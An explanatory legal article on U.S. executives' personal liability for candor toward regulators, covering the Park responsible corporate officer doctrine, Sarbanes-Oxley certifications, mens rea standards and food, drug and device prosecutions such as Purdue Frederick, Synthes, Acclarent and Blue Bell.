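# Personal liability of executives for candor toward regulators: the Park doctrine, Sarbanes-Oxley certification and signed AI safety attestations

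## Why hold an executive, and not only the company, answerable to a regulator?

Executive liability is senior officers' personal legal responsibility for what their company does or tells the government. In the United States, a company ordinarily pays the fine for its own breaches, and its board decides whether anyone loses a job. Two bodies of law also hold executives personally responsible. The Park doctrine, or responsible corporate officer doctrine, developed under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA) and is named after the 1975 Supreme Court case *United States v. Park*. Under it, a court can convict an officer who had authority to prevent or correct a food or drug violation, even if the officer took no part in it and didn't know about it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a run of accounting scandals, requires the chief executive and finance chief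 of a publicly traded company to sign personally for its quarterly and annual reports. Some proposals would now ask the heads of AI companies for a comparable signature about safety.

Both laws respond to a practical difficulty, which is that regulators see little of a company at first hand. An inspector may visit a factory a few days a year, and otherwise the agency relies on test results, incident reports and accounts prepared by the company's own staff. Some of this reporting is close to automatic. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, mention power plants, which must report key pollutants hourly, but they add that most companies have no duty so specific. Elsewhere somebody has to decide whether to mention a worrying result, how worrying to make it sound, and whether to run the test again first. Candor toward a regulator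 depends on these decisions. When people make them badly, the agency may not learn of a problem for years, until, as Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer put it in a shorter essay on the same work, the harm is too visible to ignore.

### Why a fine on the company may miss the person who decides

The usual remedy is to fine the company. On the standard economic account, a fine deters only if the company expects to lose more by breaking the rule than it gains, and the expected loss is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In *No Soul to Damn*, the law professor John Coffee (1981) gives the example of a company that stands to gain $1 million from a crime. If the risk of punishment is 25%, a $4 million fine only makes the company indifferent. If the risk is 8%, the fine has to be $12.5 million to do the same, and a company worth $10 million cannot pay that. Coffee called this the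 deterrence trap. It arises more often when the government catches fewer offenders, and he thought most corporate crimes were easy to hide, because a customer who buys an unsafe product may never learn of the hazard.

Even a fine that the company can afford is paid by the wrong people, because the money belongs to the shareholders, most of whom had no say in the matter and did not know about it. People who are not critics of business make this complaint too. Paul Atkins, who now chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees public companies, wrote with Bradley Bondi in 2008 that "Corporations do not act; individuals do". Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, quotes that line in its report on individual liability.

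The fine also comes late. Steinbuch (2012), in *The Executive Internalization Approach to High Risk Corporate Behavior*, observed that a company often pays for harm to the public after the executives responsible have left, while the profits from that harm arrived at once. Admati and colleagues add that fines may account too little for the delay, since a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar earned today.

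An executive's interests also may not match the company's. A good year can bring the executive a bonus, a promotion or a gain from a rising share price, and the executive keeps the promotion even if the company is later fined. Coffee gives a numerical example involving a lower-level manager. Suppose a crime carries a 40% risk of detection, which is too high to appeal to the company, but obeying the law carries a 50% risk that the manager will miss a profit target and lose the job. The crime is then quite a sensible bet for the manager. Similarly, someone who withholds a bad test result keeps the launch date, and the company pays if the result comes out later.

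Economists have argued that if fines were large enough, the company would police its own employees by docking their pay or dismissing them, and the government would not need to penalize individuals. This argument holds up well when misconduct is likely to be detected and the company is rich. But managers can hide misconduct from their employer as well as from the government, and a company has little reason to look for it if any fine it could pay would be too small to deter it. Admati and colleagues add that when misconduct is profitable even after the fine, shareholders do not want to stop it, and tying a manager's pay closely to shareholders' interests will encourage it. The case for personal liability is therefore strongest for conduct that is profitable and hard to detect, as withholding bad news from a regulator often is.

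### The legal vocabulary

Liability may be civil or criminal. In a civil case, an agency or a private party asks a court for money or for an order, such as one that bars a person from serving as an officer of a public company. It generally has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the government prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and can ask for a prison sentence. A company can also be prosecuted for what an employee did in the course of the job, but a court cannot imprison it.

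Under the U.S. Code's *Sentencing classification of offenses*, a crime with a maximum sentence of more than one year in prison is a felony, and one with a maximum of a year or less is, with minor exceptions, a misdemeanor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024), individuals can generally be fined up to $250,000 for a felony and $100,000 for the most serious class of misdemeanor, but a court may instead impose twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. The standard fines are small for an executive with large holdings of company stock, so the conviction and the prison term matter more.

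The most important question about any of these offences is what the prosecution must prove about the defendant's mental state, or *mens rea*. Federal law has no general definitions of mental states, so the same word can mean different things in different statutes, but the main levels are clear enough. They are ordered here from least to most blameworthy.

- **Strict liability** needs no proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness. A driver whose speedometer reads low, through no fault of the driver's, has still broken the speed limit.
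- **Negligence** is a failure to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) offers the example of a customer at a rooftop restaurant who sets a glass on the ledge without a thought for the street below. Somebody bumps the glass, and it hits a passer-by.
- **Recklessness** is awareness of a substantial risk and a decision to run it anyway. The customer sees that the glass may well fall on someone, and leaves it there.
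- **Knowledge** is awareness of the facts, or practical certainty about the result. The customer drops the glass over a packed crowd, with no wish to hurt anyone but in no real doubt that it will hit somebody.
- **Willfulness**, in its commonest meaning, adds awareness that the conduct is unlawful. A householder who burns leaves in the garden knows what the fire is; one who has read the notice banning bonfires, and lights it regardless, acts willfully.

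Federal courts treat willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, but the test is demanding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defendant must have believed that a fact very probably existed and must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. An executive who had no particular suspicion and never asked does not meet this test.

The other concerns strict liability, a contested exception in criminal law. When a criminal statute does not specify a mental state, courts ordinarily presume that Congress meant to require one. They relax this presumption for public welfare offences, the category to which the Park doctrine belongs. These offences typically govern dangerous goods and carry fairly light penalties, and the theory is that anyone who deals in such goods should expect strict rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that even for these offences, a defendant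 must at least know that the business involves something dangerous or harmful.

### Answering for a violation and answering for a statement

The Park doctrine and Sarbanes-Oxley both put a named person at risk, and people often cite them together as models of executive accountability. But they punish different things, and that difference matters more for candor than the similarity does.

Under the Park doctrine, an officer answers for a violation in the condition of the company's plants or products. A drug company's chief executive might learn on Monday that a contaminated production line has already shipped some of its output, and call the regulator on Tuesday. The regulator would want that call, and it may well persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, but the violation had already occurred by Monday, and the call may even supply evidence of it. The doctrine therefore affects candor only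 indirectly. It gives the officer a reason to look for contamination early and clean it up, which leaves less bad news to report. Once there is bad news, the threat of conviction can push the officer to speak, in the hope of leniency, or to keep quiet.

Sarbanes-Oxley holds officers answerable for what they certify. A certification is a statement, signed by a named officer, that a report is accurate or that the company has met a duty, and the Act requires two. In the Section 302 certification, the signers vouch for the accuracy of the report and for the company's controls, and the SEC enforces it through civil proceedings. The Section 906 certification is shorter, and knowingly signing a false one is a crime. Officers can avoid liability for the certification by telling the truth. A chief executive risks liability by signing a report that makes a mediocre quarter look better than it was,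 but not by signing a truthful report of a terrible one, however badly the company was managed.

That looks like a much better design for candor, but it has two limits. First, a certification applies only to what its text covers, so an officer can leave any other danger unmentioned at no personal risk. Second, if the offence is signing a statement one knows to be false, an officer is safer knowing less. Ignorance doesn't give the same protection under the Park doctrine, because the prosecution doesn't have to prove knowledge.

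Executives are also commonly unaware of problems below them, often through no fault of their own. Coffee argued that most corporate crime begins in lower and middle management, and that people who speak frankly within their own work group will edit the facts before passing them up, to make the group look good. A chief executive may therefore sign in good faith a report that three layers of subordinates have each made look slightly better. Sarbanes-Oxley tries to address this through disclosure controls, the procedures meant to bring reportable information to the people who sign. Economists have formally modeled whether personal liability on balance leads executives to disclose more or to learn less.

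How much either law deters executives depends on enforcement. The SEC can bring civil cases itself, but only prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and federal prosecutors work under Justice Department policies that currently favor prosecuting individuals. In March 2026 the department announced that, outside limited aggravating circumstances, it will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and fixes the problem. One reason it gave was that this lets it pursue the individuals at fault quickly. However, an executive order of May 2025, summarized in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), generally disfavors strict liability offences and gives priority to prosecuting people who knowingly violate a regulation and cause significant harm. Prosecuting an executive who knowingly signs a false report fits both policies, but prosecuting one who merely held the responsible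 position fits poorly with the order, so the threat of prosecution under Park looks much weaker in practice than the doctrine alone would suggest.

### The general case for and against

The best argument for personal liability is that it penalizes the people who make the decisions. A company cannot be imprisoned, and its wealth caps any fine. Imprisoning an executive avoids this deterrence trap because the penalty does not depend on what the company can pay. Companies can blunt a money penalty on a manager by reimbursing it, insuring against it or raising the manager's pay, but Admati and colleagues point out that it is harder to shield anyone from a criminal conviction. They conclude that criminal liability for leaders is perhaps the most powerful deterrent to serious corporate misconduct. Atkins, in a statement carried in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal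 Year 2025* (2026), says that individual accountability in general deters more strongly than the pursuit of record penalties.

The best argument against holding an executive answerable is that the person the law can reach may not be the person at fault. Responsibility in a large company is spread across many people, and a company that earns leniency by naming individuals has good reason to name someone it can spare. Dropping the requirement of fault removes the need to prove it, but punishes people for what others did, which Coffee (2022) describes as contrary to the American legal tradition. Critics of strict liability also object that it gives people no fair notice of what is criminal, as Foster (2021) reports in *Mens Rea*; their opponents answer that a blanket requirement of guilty knowledge could let corporate wrongdoers escape. Fear can also encourage bad conduct, because an executive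 who may go to prison over a subordinate's mistake has reason to hold back useful products or to bury an important warning among many trivial ones.

The objection about fault is much stronger against the Park doctrine than against a certification where signers can be punished only for knowing falsehoods, because anyone punished under the certification has at least lied. The objection about over-caution applies to both. A frightened signer can comply with a certification by disclosing everything in language so hedged that the regulator learns very little.

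## How can an executive be convicted of a food or drug offence committed by others?

The Park doctrine is a reading of two provisions of the FDCA. Section 331 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code lists the prohibited acts. The best known is shipping an adulterated or misbranded (wrongly labeled, for instance) food, drug, medical device or cosmetic across state lines. Another covers goods that become adulterated while a company holds them for sale, and most of the warehouse cases fall under it. Food counts as adulterated if it is held in insanitary conditions where it may have become contaminated, so the government doesn't have to find filth in the food itself. The list also prohibits "the causing thereof", and the doctrine depends on that phrase because an officer who never touched the goods may still have caused the violation.

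The list also includes withholding information from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and giving it false information. It is a crime to leave out certain required reports, to refuse an inspector entry, to falsify a report of a serious side effect from certain products, or to submit a required medical device report that is materially misleading. Only some of these offences require knowledge. An officer could therefore be convicted under the text of the Park doctrine offences for a report that the company never sent, but the cases have been about other things. Gurney, Shapiro and Mays (2007), in *The Crime of Doing Nothing*, counted 13 reported cases in half a century that relied on the officer's position alone. Ten concerned dirty food premises, and the other three concerned contaminated intravenous fluids, contaminated eye implants and a drug sold without the required prescription.

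Under 21 U.S.C. § 333(a)(1), any person who commits a prohibited act is guilty of a misdemeanor and faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, though general federal law now allows larger fines. The provision does not mention intent, knowledge or care. Under (a)(2), the same act is a felony, with up to three years in prison, if the person already has a conviction under the section or acts "with the intent to defraud or mislead".

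A repeat offender can commit the felony without a guilty mind. In *United States v. Marschall* (2023), the defendant argued that the government had to prove he knew the drugs he shipped were misbranded. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed his conviction under (a)(2).

Intent to mislead matters more for candor, and the courts had to decide whom the defendant must intend to mislead. James Bradshaw sold steroids by mail and argued that he had deceived nobody because his buyers knew what they were getting. But he had labeled his packages as vitamins, used false names and misled Florida officials to obtain a wholesaler's permit. The Eleventh Circuit held in *United States v. Bradshaw* (1988) that an intent to mislead the FDA or a state regulator is enough. It reasoned that Congress must have seen the FDA as a possible victim, because several of the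 prohibited acts, such as refusing an inspection, concern only the government. It added that anyone who misleads the agency also indirectly misleads the public it protects. By the time of the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Arlen* (1991), three appeals courts had taken this view.

Judges have disagreed about how closely the deceit must be tied to the violation. In *United States v. Gary Duane Ellis* (2003), a case about an unregistered kitchen drug laboratory, a separate opinion argued that the government had to prove that the failure to register was itself intended to mislead, and that deceiving the agency about something else was not enough.

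### Dotterweich: the officer as well as the company

Neither section mentions corporate officers. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the misdemeanor applies to them. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. According to Gurney and colleagues, the charges arose from one physician's order, in which one drug contained a wrong ingredient and another was weaker than its label stated. Dotterweich's only personal connection to the shipment was a general instruction to employees to fill physicians' orders. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts.

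The appeals court reversed the conviction. It reasoned from an exception, still in section 333(c), that protects a seller who holds a supplier's signed guaranty that the goods are lawful. Normally only the business would obtain such a guaranty, so the judges concluded that Congress meant only the business to face the penalties, unless the company was a mere front for its owner. The Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by five votes to four.

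Justice Felix Frankfurter's majority opinion relies heavily on the purpose of the Act. People cannot protect themselves against bad food and drugs, and Congress had raised the penalties in 1938 partly because some manufacturers treated the old ones as a license fee. Frankfurter wrote that a company acts only through individuals, and that the law had traditionally treated everyone responsible for a misdemeanor as equally guilty. The offence therefore covers all who have "a responsible share" in the unlawful transaction. He conceded that this could be hard on people unaware of any wrongdoing, but reasoned that they at least had an opportunity to inform themselves, while the public was helpless. He declined to define who has a responsible share and left that question to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

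Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the four dissenters, argued that guilt is personal and that courts may not convict people of something they neither took part in nor knew about unless Congress has clearly authorized it. His best evidence was the drafting history. Early versions of the 1938 bill made directors and officers liable if they "authorized, ordered, or did" the unlawful acts, but Congress dropped the clause. Frankfurter attributed the Act's silence about individuals to brevity. Murphy seems to have had the stronger argument, because the majority adopted a broader rule than the one Congress had dropped. Even the dropped clause would probably not have covered Dotterweich, since a Senate report explained that its drafters did not want to punish officers who merely gave subordinates lawful work that the subordinates then did unlawfully.

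### Park: the duty to prevent

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in 1975 in *United States v. Park*, which involved a much larger company. John Park was president and chief executive of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about the company's Philadelphia warehouse, which had rodent nests and gnawed holes among the bales of flour. In November and December 1971, inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse. They found droppings around the entire edge of one basement and a hole chewed in a bale of lime Jello.

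The FDA's Baltimore office wrote to Park in January 1972. He consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the company's Baltimore division was investigating and would correct the problems. When inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found signs of rodents and some contaminated food.

The government charged Acme and Park with five misdemeanor counts, four from the first Baltimore inspection and one from the second. Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and did not believe he could have done anything more constructive than what they were already doing. On cross-examination he admitted that he had received the 1970 letter, that largely the same people handled sanitation in both cities, and that the Baltimore problem showed the system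 "wasn't working perfectly".

The judge told the jurors that Park's title did not require them to find him guilty. He said they could convict Park even if he had not taken part personally, but only if he had "a responsible relationship to the issue". Park's lawyer objected that the instruction did not define this phrase. The jury convicted Park on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted Park without finding any wrongful action on his part, such as gross negligence.

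The Supreme Court restored the conviction by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act requires responsible officers to seek out and remedy violations and, primarily, to put in place measures that prevent them. An officer who has the power to do this but fails to has caused the violation, and the prosecution does not have to prove any further wrongful act. A chief executive in Philadelphia could therefore be convicted over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse because of his own failure to act, even if someone else let them in.

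The prosecution did not need the 1970 letter to prove this offence. Burger held that the jury could hear about it because Park had argued in his defence that he relied on subordinates, and the letter showed that he had reason to doubt that arrangement. Burger added that even if no chief executive could control daily conditions in the company's 874 shops, that did not mean Park was unable to prevent or promptly fix basic hygiene failures in its 16 warehouses.

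Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting with two colleagues, agreed with much of this. He thought the majority had described a negligence standard, which he accepted, but he objected that nobody had explained it to the jury. In his view, telling jurors to convict if Park was "responsible", without saying what that meant, amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they thought him guilty. The trial judge was apparently uneasy too. He had told the lawyers that he disagreed with *Dotterweich*, which he read as preventing him from defining the term.

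### What the prosecution must prove

After *Park*, a misdemeanor case against an officer has three elements, and the prosecution must prove each beyond a reasonable doubt.

1. A prohibited act took place, such as holding food in a rodent-infested warehouse.
2. The officer's position in the company carried responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or to correct it promptly.
3. The officer failed to do so.

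The third element adds little in most cases, since a violation usually shows that nobody prevented it. Disputes are mostly about the second, which stops the prosecution from relying on a job title. In *United States v. New England Grocers Supply Co* (1980), a federal district judge in Massachusetts reversed a company president's conviction because the magistrate had based it on his being president. But the judge admitted that the line between holding a position and having a responsible relationship to the violation was "arguably no wider than a corporate bylaw".

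Whether an officer had authority over the violation can still decide a case. In *United States v. Gel Spice Co., Inc.* (1984), heard in a federal district court in New York, two brothers were officers of a spice importer and held equal shares in it. Barry Engel, the president, chose the pest control methods and hired the exterminators, and the judge convicted him on all ten counts. Andre Engel, the vice president, ran sales. He had been at the warehouse during three of the FDA's inspections, but the judge acquitted him because the government had not proved that he had authority over sanitation. The authority requirement therefore protects an officer in a different department quite well, but it protects a chief executive much less, because a chief executive's authority normally extends to every department.

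### The impossibility defence

Burger also wrote that the Act does not require what is "objectively impossible", and that an officer may argue at trial that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. To raise this defence, the officer must produce enough evidence to put the matter in issue. The prosecution must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he did have the power. If he produces no evidence, the prosecution has to prove only the three elements.

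What counts as powerless is less clear. In *New England Grocers*, the Massachusetts District Court considered two readings. Under the first, the defence only lets officers dispute that their position gave them any power over the problem, which any defendant could already do. Under the second, officers who concede that they had authority can still win by showing that the violation happened despite their extraordinary care. The judge chose the second, partly because a further conviction can bring a severe sentence. In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Y. Hata & Company, Limited* (1976), government lawyers argued for a stricter reading, under which an officer has the defence only if he could not have stopped the violation even by suspending the company's food storage. The judges declined to choose between the readings.

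Under the government's reading, a chief executive could hardly ever use the defence, because almost any head of a company can order a warehouse to stop taking in food. Under the Massachusetts reading, an excellent system of prevention might be enough.

Even on the generous reading, defendants have struggled. Minoru Hata's company had known since August 1971 that birds were getting into its warehouse in Hawaii and eating the rice. It tried various devices, and when inspectors came in May and June 1972 it was planning to build a huge wire cage. Its lawyers stated that the materials had not yet arrived from the mainland. The Ninth Circuit replied that a wire cage was hardly a new idea and that the company could have thought of it months earlier. Gel Spice had used four outside exterminators between 1974 and 1979. The judge did not consider this extraordinary care either, because bait boxes had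 been left untended and a hole in a door that inspectors had noted in March 1977 was still open in July.

### Strict liability or a demanding form of negligence?

Lawyers usually call this strict liability. *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) uses the term, and Gurney and colleagues, whose firm had defended the drug company Purdue Frederick, call the liability both strict and vicarious, meaning that it also punishes one person for what another did. The statute's text supports them, since section 333(a)(1) mentions no mental state, while (a)(2) does. In *Dotterweich*, the Supreme Court accepted that the burden could fall on a person "otherwise innocent", and in *Park* it refused to make the prosecution prove wrongful action. Burger also noted that the Senate had voted in 1948 to limit the offence to willful or grossly negligent violations,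 but that the change did not survive negotiations with the House.

Much in *Park* also sounds like negligence. Burger wrote that a responsible relationship to a violation "imports some measure of blameworthiness". He quoted an earlier case to the effect that the Act punishes neglect where the law requires care, and that the accused could usually have prevented the violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect. A defence of impossibility also makes more sense if the officer's fault matters. Congress declined to require *gross* negligence in 1948, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because Congress may have been content with ordinary negligence.

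The government has at times described the offence this way. In 1976 the FDA's parent department told a Senate committee that "It is the officer's personal neglect that is punishable" (quoted in Gurney et al.). But the department was opposing an amendment that would have written negligence into the statute, so it had a reason to present the existing law as mild.

On balance, *Park* describes a duty of care but lets the prosecution prove a breach with very little evidence. In an ordinary negligence case, the prosecution has to show that a reasonable person would have acted differently. Under *Park*, it has to show a violation and the officer's authority over it, and the jury may infer from those facts that the officer failed to take care. The officer then has to produce evidence of something well above reasonable care. For an officer who took only reasonable care, the result is the same as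 under strict liability. Whether the offence is called strict liability has some practical importance now, because Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, lists the FDCA among the statutes affected by the May 2025 executive order on strict liability.

The idea has also spread to environmental law. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act both define "person", for their criminal penalties, to include "any responsible corporate officer", the kind of explicit warning that Murphy had looked for in the FDCA. Gurney and colleagues cite *United States v. Iverson*, a 1998 Clean Water Act case in which the Ninth Circuit held that an officer need only have authority over the polluting activity and need not have used it. However, the main crimes under both Acts require negligence or knowledge, so the prosecution must still prove a mental state even when the officer's position makes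 up for a lack of personal participation.

### Two officers and one warehouse

Suppose an FDA inspector finds mice in a company's flour warehouse in March. The agency sends a warning letter to the vice president for operations, who tells the warehouse manager to deal with it and does not follow up. In April the inspector comes back and finds more mice. The chief executive never saw the letter and did not know about the problem.

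The vice president has almost no defence. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Starr* (1976) had very similar facts. Mice fled into a food warehouse when a farmer plowed the field next door. After a first inspection, the company's officers told the janitor to clean up, but he ignored them. Dean Starr, the officer in charge of the warehouse, did not check on him during the month before the second inspection. Starr argued that the janitor had sabotaged the company, but the judges held that an officer's duty includes anticipating the failings of the people he delegates to. They also thought that anyone with minimal foresight would expect mice to leave a plowed field. To have a chance, the vice president would need to show that mice got in despite something like weekly checks, a competent exterminator and a halt to deliveries.

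The chief executive can also be convicted, because there was a violation, the company's bylaws almost certainly give its head authority over warehouses, and the prosecution does not have to prove knowledge. The best defence is that the company had a rigorous system of inspections and internal reporting, which broke down in a way nobody could have foreseen. Not having been told is not enough by itself, because the jury may ask why the system allowed an FDA letter to stop one level below the chief executive. In practice the chief executive is much less likely to face charges. According to Gurney and colleagues, the government told the Court in its *Park* brief that the FDA ordinarily recommends prosecution only when an official has learned of possible violations and failed to correct them.

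Now suppose the vice president has to answer the FDA's letter. Admitting that the mice are still there leaves the misdemeanor in place. A vice president who says the warehouse is clean, knowing that it isn't, is exposed to the felony charge on the reasoning in *Bradshaw*. One who believes and repeats the manager's false report that the mice are gone has no intent to mislead, so commits no felony of that kind and still faces only the misdemeanor. The FDCA thus gives the vice president a strong reason not to lie, but a weaker reason to check the manager's report before replying.

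## Who has been convicted under the Park doctrine, and had they hidden anything?

The early Park cases were mostly about dirty food premises. Since 2007 prosecutors have also used the misdemeanor against the heads of larger drug, device and food companies. The table lists seven of these cases. Exclusion, in the last column, is a ban on taking part in federal health programs such as Medicare.

| Officers, company and year of conviction | Violation | What they knew | Had anyone misled a regulator? | Penalty |
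|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Friedman, Howard Udell and Paul Goldenheim, Purdue Frederick, 2007 | Selling the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than its rivals | They denied knowing, but admitted they had authority to stop it | Not shown; the company deceived doctors | Probation, $34.5 million between them, 12-year exclusion (length later rejected on appeal) |
| Four executives of Synthes, 2009 | Testing a bone cement on patients without permission | At least one helped decide on the tests | Yes, the company | Five to nine months in prison (sentenced in 2011) |
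| Marc Hermelin, KV Pharmaceutical, 2011 | Selling oversized morphine tablets | His plea did not settle this | Yes, a subsidiary | 17 days in jail, $1.9 million, exclusion |
| Eric and Ryan Jensen, Jensen Farms, 2013 | Selling melons contaminated with listeria | The charges did not allege knowledge | No | Probation with six months' home detention |
| Jack and Peter DeCoster, Quality Egg, 2014 | Selling eggs contaminated with salmonella | They knew of positive tests in barns and hens, but not in eggs | Yes, employees | Three months in prison and $100,000 each |
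| William Facteau and Patrick Fabian, Acclarent, 2016 | Selling a sinus device for a use the FDA had not cleared | They knew how the company was selling it | The jury found no intent to mislead | Fines of $1 million and $500,000 |
| Paul Kruse, Blue Bell, 2023 | Selling ice cream contaminated with listeria | Disputed at trial | Not shown; prosecutors said he deceived customers | $100,000 fine |

In three of the seven cases (Synthes, KV and Quality Egg), the company, a subsidiary or its employees had deceived a government agency. But no court convicted any of the 15 officers of deceiving one, because the misdemeanor does not require deception. Only Kruse clearly bargained felony charges down to a misdemeanor, though prosecutors reportedly wanted felony charges against the Purdue executives too. It is hard to find an officer who had no hint of trouble, though the Jensen brothers probably come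 closest. The DeCosters did not know that their eggs were contaminated, but they knew about years of positive tests in the hen houses.

These are only the best-known cases. Keisler, Dornan, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to hear the Quality Egg case and listed several others, including the prosecution of Howard Root, head of the device maker Vascular Solutions, whom a Texas jury acquitted in 2016. No agency appears to publish a total. Misdemeanor pleas often leave no written opinion, so a search of reported cases, like the one that found 13 up to 2007, will miss some.

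### Pleas that leave the officer's knowledge open

Purdue Frederick fraudulently promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. The company pleaded guilty to a felony and paid about $600 million. According to Holland & Knight's *D.C. Circuit Invalidates Lengthy Exclusion* (2012), the three officers denied knowing about the fraud or taking part in it. They admitted only that for five and a half years they had authority to prevent or correct the misbranding and did not, according to the summary of the facts they agreed with the government in Midpage's *Friedman v. Sebelius*.

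That wording doesn't show whether an executive knew everything or nothing. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that career prosecutors had recommended felony charges against all three men and that senior Justice Department officials had not supported them. If so, the government accepted pleas that left open what the men knew, the question it had most wanted to try. Such a plea can suit both sides, since prosecutors get a conviction without proving intent and the officers don't have to admit it.

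Hermelin's case is similar. In 2010 Ethex, a subsidiary of KV, admitted two felonies for failing to report manufacturing defects to the FDA with intent to defraud or mislead, which is about as direct a failure of candor as the FDCA covers. Hermelin was chief executive of KV, but the misdemeanors he admitted concerned the tablets themselves, not the missing reports.

The Synthes case has the clearest evidence of concealment. Prosecutors said Synthes and its subsidiary Norian had surgeons try out a bone cement in spinal operations without the FDA's permission for a clinical trial, and stopped only after a third patient died on the operating table. Prosecutors also said the company did not recall the cement, which would have meant telling the FDA about the deaths, and made false statements to FDA inspectors in 2004.

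The government nevertheless charged each of the four executives with a single misdemeanor and asked for the maximum sentence of 12 months. In its sentencing memorandum, quoted by Keisler and colleagues, it conceded that the charge was "essentially a strict liability offense" but argued that the defendants had acted knowingly. The judge gave one of them, Thomas Higgins, nine months, partly because of evidence that he had personally taken part in the decisions to go ahead with the trials. Prosecutors thus obtained prison terms for knowing misconduct without having to prove knowledge to a jury.

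### Two cases that began with felony charges

The Acclarent case, which did go to a jury, is the best test of how hard it is to prove that an executive meant to mislead the FDA. Lipez (2023) gives the history in *United States of America v. William Facteau*, his opinion for the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Acclarent designed the Stratus, a small perforated balloon, to sit in the sinuses and release a steroid over about two weeks. But in August 2006 it asked the FDA to clear the device as a spacer that would hold open a passage after surgery and moisten the area with saline. The company's advisers understood that the holes were too large for saline, which would quickly run out.

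Facteau, the chief executive, had approved a plan to get clearance for saline first and seek it for the steroid later. The FDA granted the saline clearance within weeks. In 2007 Acclarent asked for new wording that would let doctors inject another "therapeutic agent". The agency refused and said such a change would need a new application. The FDA found that Acclarent's first clinical study put patients at significant risk, and a second study stopped after reports of adverse events. Acclarent never filed the new application but sold the device for steroid use anyway, taking in $33.5 million between 2008 and 2011.

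Some of the sales tactics were crafty. At a surgeons' conference in 2008, staff on the American side of the company's booth did not discuss uncleared uses. They sent anyone who asked what the device was for to the international side, where other staff explained how to fill it with steroid.

Prosecutors charged Facteau and Fabian, the head of sales, with fraud, conspiracy and selling the device with intent to defraud or mislead. After a 30-day trial, the jury acquitted them of all these charges but convicted them of ten misdemeanors. The opinion does not explain why the jurors found no intent to mislead, but some evidence favored the defendants. Doctors may lawfully use a cleared device in ways the FDA has not cleared, and sales staff had instructions to tell surgeons that the American clearance covered only saline. The company also told the FDA in a March 2010 letter that surgeons were mostly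 using the device for other purposes. The letter did not protect the two men from the misdemeanor convictions, and some of the charged shipments took place after it.

The verdict also shows that jurors may doubt a case without being sure the defendant was honest. *United States v. Facteau* (2023), from the Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the defendants, says that the jury found no false or misleading statements. The appeals court says only that the government failed to prove its theory of false or misleading labeling. The trial judge imposed fines and no further time in custody, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's analysis, *U.S. v. Facteau*. Facteau's $1 million fine equals the ordinary maximum for ten misdemeanors, at $100,000 each.

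Kruse, Blue Bell's chief executive, was convicted of the same offence, but he was first charged with conspiracy and wire fraud. In early 2015 Texas officials told the company that two of its ice cream products had tested positive for listeria. Prosecutors alleged that Kruse then had staff take products out of shops without telling customers why. The jury could not agree in 2022, and in 2023 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor of shipping adulterated food.

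When prosecutors can prove deceit, they can charge a felony and don't need the Park misdemeanor. Stewart Parnell, head of the Peanut Corporation of America, knowingly shipped salmonella-contaminated peanut products with false test certificates. A jury convicted him of felonies, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison. The Park cases therefore leave out the clearest frauds and probably understate how often food and drug executives conceal things.

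### Exclusion and *Friedman v. Sebelius*

The Purdue executives avoided prison but lost their careers. A few months after their pleas, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services moved to exclude them from federal health programs. These programs will not pay for anything an excluded person helps to supply, so companies that sell to Medicare patients cannot easily employ one. The department first set the exclusion at 20 years and later reduced it to 12.

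The law lets the department exclude anyone convicted of a "misdemeanor relating to fraud" in health care. The executives argued that their offence did not qualify, because a person can commit misdemeanor misbranding without deceiving anybody. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument by two votes to one, considering the facts of the case as well as the definition of the crime. Mondaq's *DC Circuit Holds That Former Purdue Pharma Executives Who Pleaded Guilty* explains that the department may exclude someone if the conduct behind the conviction is "factually related to fraud". The executives' convictions met this test because Purdue Frederick had committed fraud and they had admitted responsibility for failing to prevent it. The court did not require proof that they had taken part in the fraud or known of it.

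The executives had more success challenging the length of the ban. The normal period for such a misdemeanor is three years, though the department can lengthen it for aggravating circumstances. According to Fleder (2012), in *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives*, the court held that the 12-year ban was arbitrary and capricious because the department had not justified making it so much longer than bans in comparable cases, and sent the case back. The law firm Mintz (2012) still considered the ruling a win for the government, because it established that the department could exclude executives for an offence that requires no proof of intent and let the department try again to justify the 12 years.

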